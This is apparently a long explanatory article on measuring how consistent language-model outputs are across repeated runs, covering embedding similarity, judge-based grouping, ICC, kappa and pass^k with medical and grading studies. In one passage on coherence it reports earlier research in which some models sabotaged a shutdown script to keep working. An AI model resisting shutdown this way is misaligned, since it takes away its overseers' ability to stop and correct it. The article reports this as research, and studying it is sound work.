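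Averaging can raise the scores further. To test the effect of rewording, Dalla Pria and colleagues wrote five versions of each question, averaged the 30 embeddings for each version, and compared the averages. GPT-5 scored 0.962 on this test, higher than when the wording stayed the same. This is probably because averaging had removed most of the variation between runs from the reworded scores, but not from the others. Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give higher scores for this reason, and warn against comparing them with scores from pairwise methods.

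A more serious problem is that reversing a statement may hardly change its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for a grant programme. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. When one of the two sentences was negative, the similarity was 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored higher than the pair that agreed. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports the same problem with very short sentences, such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the field's usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

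For medical advice, the most important difference between two outputs is a contradiction. When Dalla Pria and colleagues changed the wording of 15 questions, "Is H5N1 transmission from one person to another possible?" had the lowest score for both models. Some answers may have said yes and others no, or they may only have stressed different evidence. The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, and the study did not check the outputs for contradictions.

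In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to check whether a set of GPT-4o answers that three doctors had graded for bias was representative. They generated three more sets with the same settings, including a temperature of zero. The wording changed noticeably, but the average cosine similarities were about 0.95, and the researchers concluded that the meaning had stayed the same.

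That may well be true of the main recommendations, but the doctors often found bias in small details. In one case, GPT-4o correctly recommended referring patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, but added that pain can be a natural part of ageing. In another, it recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient, but mentioned fears of addiction only for the Hispanic patient. A sentence like that could appear in one run and not the next while the cosine similarity stayed near 0.95, so the repeatability test gives little assurance that the doctors would have found the same biases in another set of answers.

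Cosines are not always this high. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about a published simulation study, eight times each. The average cosine was 0.664 overall, 0.750 for descriptive questions and 0.551 for questions asking for an explanation. They treat cosine similarity as only a rough guide to topical overlap and note that a low value does not necessarily mean disagreement.

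A cosine similarity is easier to interpret next to a baseline. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compares 100 replies to the same message from each of several models. Without the earlier conversation, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.751 to 0.780, while replies from different models averaged 0.443 to 0.595. A score of 0.75 is high by that standard but low compared with the bird flu results. Another useful check would be to reverse the recommendation in one output by hand and see whether the score drops.

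### What users count as consistent

Wu and colleagues tested automatic measures against the judgements of ordinary users. They had one of three small models answer each of 100 prompts ten times, then asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning on a six-point scale. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The measures included two that count shared words and phrases (BLEU and ROUGE), two that use embeddings (BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder), and semantic entropy.

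For single pairs of answers, all four similarity measures correlated with users' ratings at between 0.71 and 0.75. Counting shared words did about as well as using embeddings. When Wu and colleagues compared each answer with the other nine, the best measure, the Universal Sentence Encoder, reached 0.80. They conclude that automatic measures are imperfect enough to justify asking people more often.

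The results were worse on prompts from real conversations. For Llama's answers, the Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation was 0.91 on the story questions but 0.70 on these prompts. Story questions tend to have short factual answers, so two answers can differ in fewer ways.

Wu and colleagues also found a method that did as well as the best existing measure and needs only one output per prompt. It combines 16 statistics about the model's confidence in each token. However, it requires access to the model's token scores, and the researchers first had to fit it to users' ratings.

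Even a correlation of 0.80 shows only that a measure ranks answers in roughly the order that users would, and much of that ranking may come from easy cases, such as factual answers being more alike than open-ended ones. A measure could rank most answers well and still miss the rare pairs that contradict each other. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

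A language model acting as a judge may come closer to human opinion. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that judges told which differences matter for each kind of task had a correlation of 0.93 with human annotations, compared with 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for measures of vocabulary. The study was about variety in outputs, so the figures may not carry over exactly to judging contradictions.

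### When a difference is a fault

Even a perfect rule for deciding when two outputs are the same can't show whether a difference is a problem. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent system could still give conflicting answers. If the question is ambiguous, the system may answer different readings of it on different runs. It may also be indifferent between the answers and pick more or less at random when forced to choose.

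They illustrate both with earlier research. Some models sabotaged a shutdown script that would have interrupted their work, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared when the instructions prioritized allowing the shutdown over finishing the task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their answers seemed to reveal preferences between nations. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

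To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back. The models could answer freely, including by answering that a question was unclear, and giving that answer every time counted as a single position.

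The researchers ran each model 20 times per question. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 outputs together and sorted them into groups of compatible positions. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the groups.

The 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of about 0.06 nats. When 19 outputs take one position on a question and one takes another, the entropy is 0.20 nats. A model would therefore average 0.06 if it had one stray output on three questions in ten and none on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 outputs took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

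Models that researchers had finetuned, or trained further, on narrow and mostly harmful material to study misbehaviour were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The two least consistent finetuned models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency. But other finetuned models contradicted themselves more than ordinary models without losing any mathematical ability.

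Much depends on the judge, and Graham and colleagues tested it in several ways:

- They shuffled the outputs and repeated the judging three times. The passes agreed on whether a set contained one position or several 92% of the time.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, gave the same verdict as the main judge on 92% of sets.
- On 87 artificial sets with known groups, the judge made no mistakes. Some sets expressed one opinion in several languages, and others hid a single dissenting output among 20.
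- When the judge split a set, a program that grouped the outputs by embedding similarity also split it 95% of the time.

The last check is weaker than the others. The embedding program found 6.3 groups per set on average, while the judge found 1.5. A program that splits outputs this readily will separate nearly any outputs that the judge separates. The gap is better evidence about embeddings, which separated many outputs that the judge considered compatible. Embeddings can therefore err in both directions, by rating contradictory answers as highly similar and by splitting up compatible ones.

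None of the checks compared the judge's groups with groups people made from the real outputs. The judge also had instructions not to invent contradictions, which makes false alarms less likely but may lead it to miss subtle conflicts. Graham and colleagues accept this trade-off and say that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent. Twenty runs can also miss rare contradictions. If a contradiction appears in 1% of a model's runs, a set of 20 has an 82% chance of not including it.

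In a smaller test, they used entropy to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. They asked 20 mostly factual questions neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as a tip or a threat, and collected 20 outputs for each version. If G is the group an output falls in and V is the version of the question, then:

H(G) = H(G | V) + I(G; V)

The left side is the entropy of all 60 outputs together. The first term on the right is the average entropy within one version, and the second is the extra entropy from differences between versions. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, the first term was several times larger than the second, so most of the contradictions would have appeared even if nobody had changed the wording.

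(Graham and colleagues also use pairwise agreement, modal share and entropy to dispute a claim that larger models are less coherent.)

### Tasks where variety is wanted

In brainstorming and creative writing, it is a failure when outputs agree. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) calls this failure homogenisation. It can happen within one model, when repeated runs return the same ideas, and between models, when separately trained models return similar ones.

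The rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same matters as much for creative prompts as for factual questions. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* describes models that kept returning to river metaphors on a creative prompt, even with random sampling. Comparing the exact text would have shown plenty of variety, but comparing the ideas would have shown very little. The right kind of variety also depends on the task. Several runs on a mathematics problem should reach the same answer, but a student may benefit from seeing different ways to solve it.

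To simulate a survey, researchers sometimes give a model a description of a person and ask how that person would answer a question. The model should predict individuals correctly and also reproduce the mix of opinions in the real population, but these aims can conflict. Suppose 70% of people with a certain description would answer yes and 30% would answer no. A model that always predicts yes will be right about 70% of them, but none of the simulated answers will be no. A model that predicts yes for a random 70% of them will reproduce the mix, but it will be right about only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

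In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) measured both quality and consistency. They had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 real respondents from six facts about each person, such as age, education and political party. "Agreement" here means that a prediction matches the respondent's actual answer, so it measures quality. To measure consistency, they also ran the original prompt ten times per respondent.

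Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent between runs, but it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent and erred in the other direction, predicting that every respondent would agree.

Huang and Lee then rewrote the prompt in the style of a formal survey record. On a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents but moved its overall mix of answers further from the real one. For the other two models, the formal prompt brought the mix closer. Researchers therefore have to check both individual agreement and the overall mix. But the adverse effect was small and appeared in one model on one of two questions, so it does not show that better individual predictions usually distort the mix. The agreement score,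 a weighted kappa, rose because the predictions were more spread out. The errors did not shrink, so the improvement for individuals was partly illusory.

### Variation and minimum standards

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* for preserving variation between runs, and reject the idea, which they associate with Thinking Machines Lab, that it is a bug to fix. They argue that testing a model with a single deterministic run hides how much its answers vary and may miss a harmful output that occurs once in many runs. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take the most common answer also need the runs to differ.

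These are good reasons to run a model many times when testing it, but weaker reasons to object to deterministic software, because a system can produce varied outputs that are also exactly reproducible, as LMSYS's separate seeds show.

A tester may see the whole distribution of outputs, but a user normally sees one output and has to act on it. A patient who receives bad advice gains nothing from the good advice that other runs would have produced. Users therefore need every output to meet the same minimum standard, even if the outputs differ in other ways.

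Joshi and colleagues also allow outputs to vary. One of their goals is "semantic stability", meaning that random sampling should preserve safety, constraints and broad meaning. The two sides then disagree less about whether outputs may vary than about which parts may. A shop that asks for ten lamp advertisements will want ten different ideas, but all ten should state the correct price and a two-year guarantee. An evaluator could apply a strict sameness rule to the price and guarantee, and count variety in everything else as a success.

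## Test-retest coefficients for model outputs

Pairwise agreement counts every match, including those that would occur by chance. Psychologists and doctors have long used coefficients that correct for chance, or that compare differences between runs with differences between items. They developed these coefficients for people, for example to check whether someone who takes the same test twice gets a similar score. Many studies of repeated model outputs, especially in medicine, now report them. They need careful interpretation, because a coefficient of 0.6 can describe a very stable model or a rather unstable one, depending on the questions.

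### Observed scores and true scores

Classical test theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The theory assumes that the errors average zero and have no correlation with the true scores. The variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

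Reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The term "true score" is misleading, because it means the average score over an unlimited number of repetitions, whether or not that average is correct. For the kitchen scale that always read about 20 grams too high, the true score is also about 20 grams too high. The scale's systematic error is part of T, and only its random error counts as E. Similarly, System A's "true" answer to the guarantee question is one year, although the guarantee lasts two years.

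When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, an item's true score in classical test theory is the probability that the system answers it correctly. A question that the system gets wrong in every run has a true score of 0 and no measurement error, because every observed score equals the true score.

### Models as respondents and as instruments

A model can have two roles in a repeated-run study. As a respondent, it answers questions and a grader scores its answers. As an instrument, it is the grader and scores texts such as student essays. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) makes a similar distinction in psychology between using a model as a research tool and studying the model itself. Researchers who use a model as a tool want to learn about something outside it, such as the texts it sorts or scores.

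The rows of the item-by-run table differ between the two roles. For a respondent, each row is a question, and a high coefficient means that the questions the model answers well in one run are mostly the ones it answers well in the next. For an instrument, each row is a text, and a high coefficient means that the model scores the same texts highly each time. In neither role does the coefficient show whether the answers or the grades are right. (A respondent's coefficient also includes any inconsistency in the grader.)

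Test-retest coefficients suit measuring instruments, such as school tests, better than they suit generative models. A test is meant to tell strong students from weak ones, so it makes sense to compare its errors with the differences between students. A shop that uses a chatbot, however, wants it to answer every question equally well. If it did, the coefficients would fall to zero or become impossible to calculate.

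### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items and not from differences between runs. It is an estimate of reliability as defined above. The choice between its two main forms depends on whether a shift that affects every item equally should count as disagreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives formulas for both. With n items and k runs, they are:

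Consistency: ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

Absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

The three mean squares come from an analysis of variance. MSR reflects how much the row averages (items) differ, MSC how much the column averages (runs) differ, and MSE the remaining variation.

Suppose a model grades three essays at 3, 5 and 7 points in one run and at 5, 7 and 9 in another. The order of the essays and the gaps between them are the same, so the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67, because every essay gained two points. If the pass mark is 6, the second essay fails in one run and passes in the other, so a school should look at the absolute-agreement ICC.

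For true repeats, the two forms should give nearly the same value, since nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. A clear gap between the two values suggests that something changed between runs, such as the model version.

Many studies use an older notation, usually ICC(3,1) for consistency and ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement. The 1 means the coefficient describes a single run. A k in its place means the coefficient describes the average of k runs, and it will be higher than the single-run coefficient.

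Here is the ICC for the correctness scores of Systems A, B and C, plus a system that is always right:

| System | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | ICC on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

A and C have an ICC of 1 because each always answers six questions correctly and the other four incorrectly, so all the variation in their scores lies between questions. B has the same success probability on every question, so all its variation lies between runs. The formula gives −0.25 for B's 50 scores because exactly three right answers on every question is more even than chance would produce, but researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero. The last system has no variation of either kind, so the formula divides zero by zero.

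An ICC of 0 doesn't necessarily mean outcomes are unstable. A system with a 99% chance of success on every question would also have an ICC of 0, even though any two of its runs would have the same outcome 98% of the time. An ICC of 1 doesn't mean the answers are good, either. If A got questions 1 to 6 wrong and 7 to 10 right on every run, its accuracy would fall to 40% and its ICC would still be 1.

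### Kappa and alpha

Kappa is for scores that fall into categories, such as right and wrong or the options in a multiple-choice test. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa compares two runs. Its p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum over all categories of the category's share in the first run times its share in the second. Fleiss' kappa allows any number of runs. Its p_o, the observed agreement, is pairwise agreement averaged over the items, and its p_e is the sum of the squared category shares across all runs. Weighted kappa counts near misses, such as grades of 2 and 3 for the same answer, as partial agreement.

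Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between runs on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with missing runs, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two scores, so it also works for ranks and quantities. With complete data in plain categories, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. For right-or-wrong scores, the ICC is usually close to both.

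Kappa can measure answer consistency, using the answers themselves as categories, or outcome consistency, using right and wrong. For answers, it works best when every item has the same options. "30 days" isn't a plausible answer to a question about the shop's opening hours, so its overall frequency doesn't give a meaningful rate of chance agreement for that question.

### Why equal agreement can give unequal coefficients

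Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions twice, and a grader marks every answer right or wrong:

| | Right in both | Wrong in both | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Second system | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The first system was right 95% of the time in each round, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The actual agreement is slightly lower, at 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The second system was right half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

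This effect is called the kappa paradox. On a widely used scale, a kappa of −0.05 is "poor" and 0.80 is "substantial", so someone who saw only the kappas would choose the system that is wrong half the time.

The kappas are correct and reflect a real difference between the systems. The first system made five mistakes in each round and never repeated one, so its first-round mistakes do not help predict its second-round mistakes. The second system repeated 45 of its 50 mistakes. Kappa does not show how often the outcome changes on a second attempt, which is 10% for both systems.

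In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025) reported a second coefficient, Gwet's AC, because unbalanced categories can distort kappa. Gwet's AC estimates chance agreement differently, and for the two systems described above it would be 0.89 and 0.80. These values fit the intuition that the first system is at least as stable as the second, but they don't show that none of the first system's mistakes recurred. Publishing the four counts avoids having to choose between the coefficients. Hyeamang and colleagues also dropped completeness and coherence as grading categories after a pilot in which graders gave every answer the same rating in each, which left kappa undefined.

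The ICC has the same weakness, and a study of advice about weight-loss surgery contains a striking example. Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, put 40 patient questions to seven chatbots twice. Surgeons scored each answer from −1 (completely inaccurate or potentially harmful) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive). The chatbots date from late 2023, but the statistical problem is independent of their age:

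| Chatbot | Identical scores | Mean score (standard deviation) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 38 of 40 | 2.91 (0.33) | 0.586 |
| Bing | 25 of 40 | 2.46 (1.03) | 0.574 |

ChatGPT-3.5's score changed on 2 questions and Bing's on 15, yet their intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) are almost equal, and Izadi and colleagues class both as "fair". ChatGPT-3.5 earned the top score on nearly every question, so its scores varied very little between questions and the two changes made up a large part of the total variance. Bing's scores had almost ten times the variance, so many more of them could change at the same ICC.

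The spread of the items matters just as much when the model is the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how strongly the verdicts on different checklist points correlate. It needs only one run, but like the ICC it depends on how much the items differ. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable by this measure than Claude Haiku 4.5.

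The near-tie was partly luck, because the model's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. If the errors had been independent, it would have averaged 0.470. Zhu also ran simulations that kept the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. In these, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore objects to treating a reliability below 0.7 as proof that a model can't be a judge, and recommends reporting the spread of the items with any coefficient.

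### What medical studies have found

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked each question twice, in separate conversations, in two rounds that started ten days apart. Two respiratory physicians, who didn't know which model or round each answer came from, judged whether it was clinically acceptable. They later compared the two answers to each question and counted them as consistent if a patient would be expected to do the same thing after reading either one.

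| Model | Acceptable in first round | Consistent pairs | Kappa for acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 89.3% | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 84.7% | 0.59 |

The kappa paradox can't explain this ranking, because ChatGPT-5.5 had the highest kappa even though it also had the most acceptable answers, which would tend to lower kappa. Xiao and colleagues stress that two consistent answers may both be unsafe. Repeated failure appears to have been common. ChatGPT-5.5's kappa and its acceptability in each round imply that, of the 18 questions it failed in the first round, it failed roughly 15 again in the second.

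The researchers used the public websites, which showed a model's name but not its exact version or settings. Some differences between rounds may therefore come from changes to the systems, so the study measures reproducibility over about ten days rather than strict repeatability.

In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) found that the least accurate of five models was almost as consistent as the most accurate. They gave the models 100 prescriptions containing 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and drug interactions, and repeated the test 24 hours later. Kimi, the most accurate, found 70% of the problems and had an ICC of 0.949. GPT-4o mini, a small and dated ChatGPT model, was the least accurate. It found 45% and had an ICC of 0.936. Doubao found 52% but had the lowest ICC, 0.818.

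All of these ICCs may look high partly because some prescriptions contain more problems than others. Huang and colleagues appear to have calculated the ICCs from the number of problems found in each prescription. Even a mediocre reviewer will tend to find more problems in the same prescriptions each time, which increases the variance between prescriptions.

Two older studies are more informative about errors, because they ran each question many times and counted how many questions were always right, sometimes right and always wrong. In April 2024, Kochanek, Skarzynski and Jedrzejczak asked two versions of ChatGPT 30 exam questions about hearing tests, five times a day on four days (*Accuracy and Repeatability of ChatGPT Based on a Set of Multiple-Choice Questions*, 2024). In March 2025, Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues put 30 open questions about X-rays in orthodontics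 to ChatGPT-4, 30 times each (*Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, 2025). Their graders could also mark an answer as partly right.

| Study and model | Always right | Always partly right | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochanek and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 | 9 | – | 9 | 12 |
| Kochanek and colleagues, ChatGPT 4 | 15 | – | 8 | 7 |
| Morales Morillo and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 4 |

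In the hearing study, ChatGPT 4 had an average kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 within a day, and about the same between days up to a week apart. These kappas measure how consistently the model chose the same options. Values this high count as "almost perfect" agreement on the usual scale, but the model answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly and got seven of them wrong all 20 times.

In the orthodontic study, only 34.1% of the answers were fully correct, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.813. The paper's coefficients can be reproduced from the grades each question received over its 30 runs, so they measure agreement between runs, although the discussion section presents the alpha as agreement between the two graders.

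The number of questions a model appears to "always" get right depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, it has an 86% chance of being right every time in three runs, but only a 36% chance in 20.

The same pattern appears in newer models and on a much larger set of questions. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, gave two models about 3,900 questions from a Chinese laboratory exam, three times each. DeepSeek-R1 got 392 questions wrong at least once, and 220 of them all three times. For ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 590 and 328. Of the questions it ever missed, each model missed 56% every time. Fleiss' kappa for the different exam papers ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and much of that agreement came from repeated mistakes. If the models had made the same number of mistakes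 at random, kappa would have been close to zero.

### Whether validity requires reliability

According to a maxim in psychological testing, a measure can't be valid unless it is reliable. For models that grade answers, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) defines reliability as how consistent the scores are and validity as whether they support their intended interpretations and uses.

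The maxim has a mathematical basis. Let Y be an outside criterion, such as grades from experts, and suppose the errors in X have no correlation with Y. Then:

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Random error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores, an effect called attenuation. Because the correlation without error can't be greater than 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of either set's reliability. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, its scores can't correlate with expert grades at more than 0.71, however good the model's average judgement is. Errors in the experts' grades lower the limit further.

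But the limit applies to the score that someone actually uses, which doesn't have to come from a single run. Averaging k independent runs leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average, ρ_k, then follows from the reliability of one run, ρ, by the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If each run has a reliability of 0.5, the mean of five runs has a reliability of 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, and the upper limit on the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.91. Low reliability therefore limits what a single run can show, but an average of several runs can still be valid.

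The Spearman-Brown formula fits real data well. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the mean of five, as the formula predicts. Averaging can improve the reliability of human ratings even more. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.20 for a single expert rating simulated counselling sessions and an estimated 0.79 for the average of 15 experts.

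In the extreme case of System B, the ICC on correctness is 0 and the average correctness score is 0.6 for every question, yet the most common answer is always right. A majority vote combines the answers themselves, so a coefficient calculated from right-or-wrong scores can't predict how well the vote will work.

Because averaging raises reliability, a study should state whether its coefficient describes one run or the average of several. Hyeamang and colleagues asked two models the same questions about anatomy images on two occasions. For the accuracy of the answers, they reported an ICC of 0.770 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.505 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.625 and 0.338. Most of the gap arises because the ICCs describe the average of two runs, and applying Spearman-Brown to the alphas gives almost the same values. The lower values apply to a student who asks once. *Can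 We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) recommends the single-run figure for systems that must respond in real time. Huang and colleagues don't state which kind of coefficient they used for prescriptions. If ChatGPT's 0.936 describes the average of two rounds, the figure for one round would be 0.88.

High reliability does not establish validity. It raises the maximum possible correlation with an outside criterion, but the actual correlation also depends on corr(T, Y), the correlation between the true score and the criterion, which can't be estimated from repeated runs alone. A model's agreement with itself is also a weaker test than its agreement with other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same outputs three times at a temperature of zero, with an ICC of 0.977, but agreement between two different judges was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha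 of 0.627. The counselling study's single-run ICCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 compare each model with itself, while the experts' 0.20 compares different people, so these figures don't show that the models rate better than a human expert.

The best evidence comes from a much larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 models each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli measured reliability with generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that separates several sources of error. Nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three reached it with two.

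A reliability of 0.80 would allow a correlation of up to 0.89 with the human grades, but the actual correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Part of that gap may come from errors in the human grades, which came from online correction services. The models also differed in strictness, even when their grades were averaged over three runs. Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it.

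## Success rates over repeated attempts

Developers of coding tools and AI agents usually run each task several times, mark each run as a success or a failure, and report how often the system succeeds. They rarely report a kappa or an ICC. The three usual measures are accuracy, pass@k and pass^k, which can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

If each run on an item succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. Averaged over the items, these three probabilities are called accuracy, pass@k and pass^k (read as "pass hat k"), respectively.

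The pass@k metric comes from code generation, where a programmer can test every candidate program automatically and keep one that works, so a single success may be enough. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits the metric to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The pass^k metric comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A company can't have the agent handle each customer's request several times and keep the best result, so it needs the agent to succeed every time.

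Researchers don't know p, so they estimate both metrics from the number of successes, c, in n runs on each item:

pass@k = average over items of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over items of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The pass^k formula gives the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. The pass@k formula is 1 minus the share in which every run failed. Both need at least k runs per item. With k = 1, both reduce to c / n, and the average of c / n across items is accuracy.

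Estimating p as c / n and raising that to the power k is simpler, but the result is too high on average. If p is 0.5, the true chance of five successes in a row is 3.1%, but the simple estimate from five runs averages 11%, because lucky sets of runs raise it by more than unlucky sets lower it. The formulas above are unbiased, meaning that their estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

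Here are the results for Systems A, B and C, with five runs per question:

| System | Accuracy | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B has the best pass@5 and the worst pass^5 because it answered every question correctly at least once but did not answer any question correctly all five times. Its scores are exactly 1 and 0 because its results are unnaturally tidy; with a true success probability of 0.6 on every question, its pass@5 would be 0.99 and its pass^5 would be 0.08. A pass@5 of 1.0 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right. A and C have the same values throughout because both metrics, like outcome consistency, depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong.

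### What a low pass^k can mean

Because pass^k depends on both quality and consistency, a low value doesn't show which is missing. B has a pass^5 of 0 because its outcomes vary, but a system that was wrong in every run would also have a pass^5 of 0. Higher values are just as ambiguous. A reaches 0.6 with 60% accuracy and no variation, but a system with a 90.3% chance of success on every question would also reach 0.6.

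A low pass^k can reflect low quality rather than inconsistency. Peng and colleagues gave 13 models 97 tasks in industrial data analysis, three times each. In some of the tasks, an early check fails and the agent should stop or change its plan. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. On the 18 tasks where the agent had to switch to a different analysis, pass^3 was zero for 11 of the 13 models. These zeros mostly reflect low quality, because the models took the right route in only 6 of their 234 first attempts and so failed these tasks almost every time. Peng and colleagues present the zeros as a failure to reproduce the right route.

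*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by accuracy in an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy from pass^k. The ratio is the chance that, after a randomly chosen run succeeds, two more runs on the same item will also succeed. It is 1 for A and C, and 0.17 for B.

The ratio still depends on accuracy, however. A system with a 90% chance of success on every item has a ratio of 0.81, and one with a 10% chance has a ratio of 0.01, yet two runs of either system have the same outcome on an item 82% of the time. The ratio measures only how repeatable successes are, which may be what a company wants to know, rather than consistency in general.

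### How the successes are spread over the items

Accuracy alone can't predict pass^k, since pass^k also depends on how the success probabilities differ between items. These three invented systems all have an accuracy of 60%:

| Success probabilities | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every item | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 on half the items, 0.3 on the other half | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 1 on six items in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |

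For k = 2 the relationship is exact:

pass^2 = accuracy² + variance of the success probabilities between items

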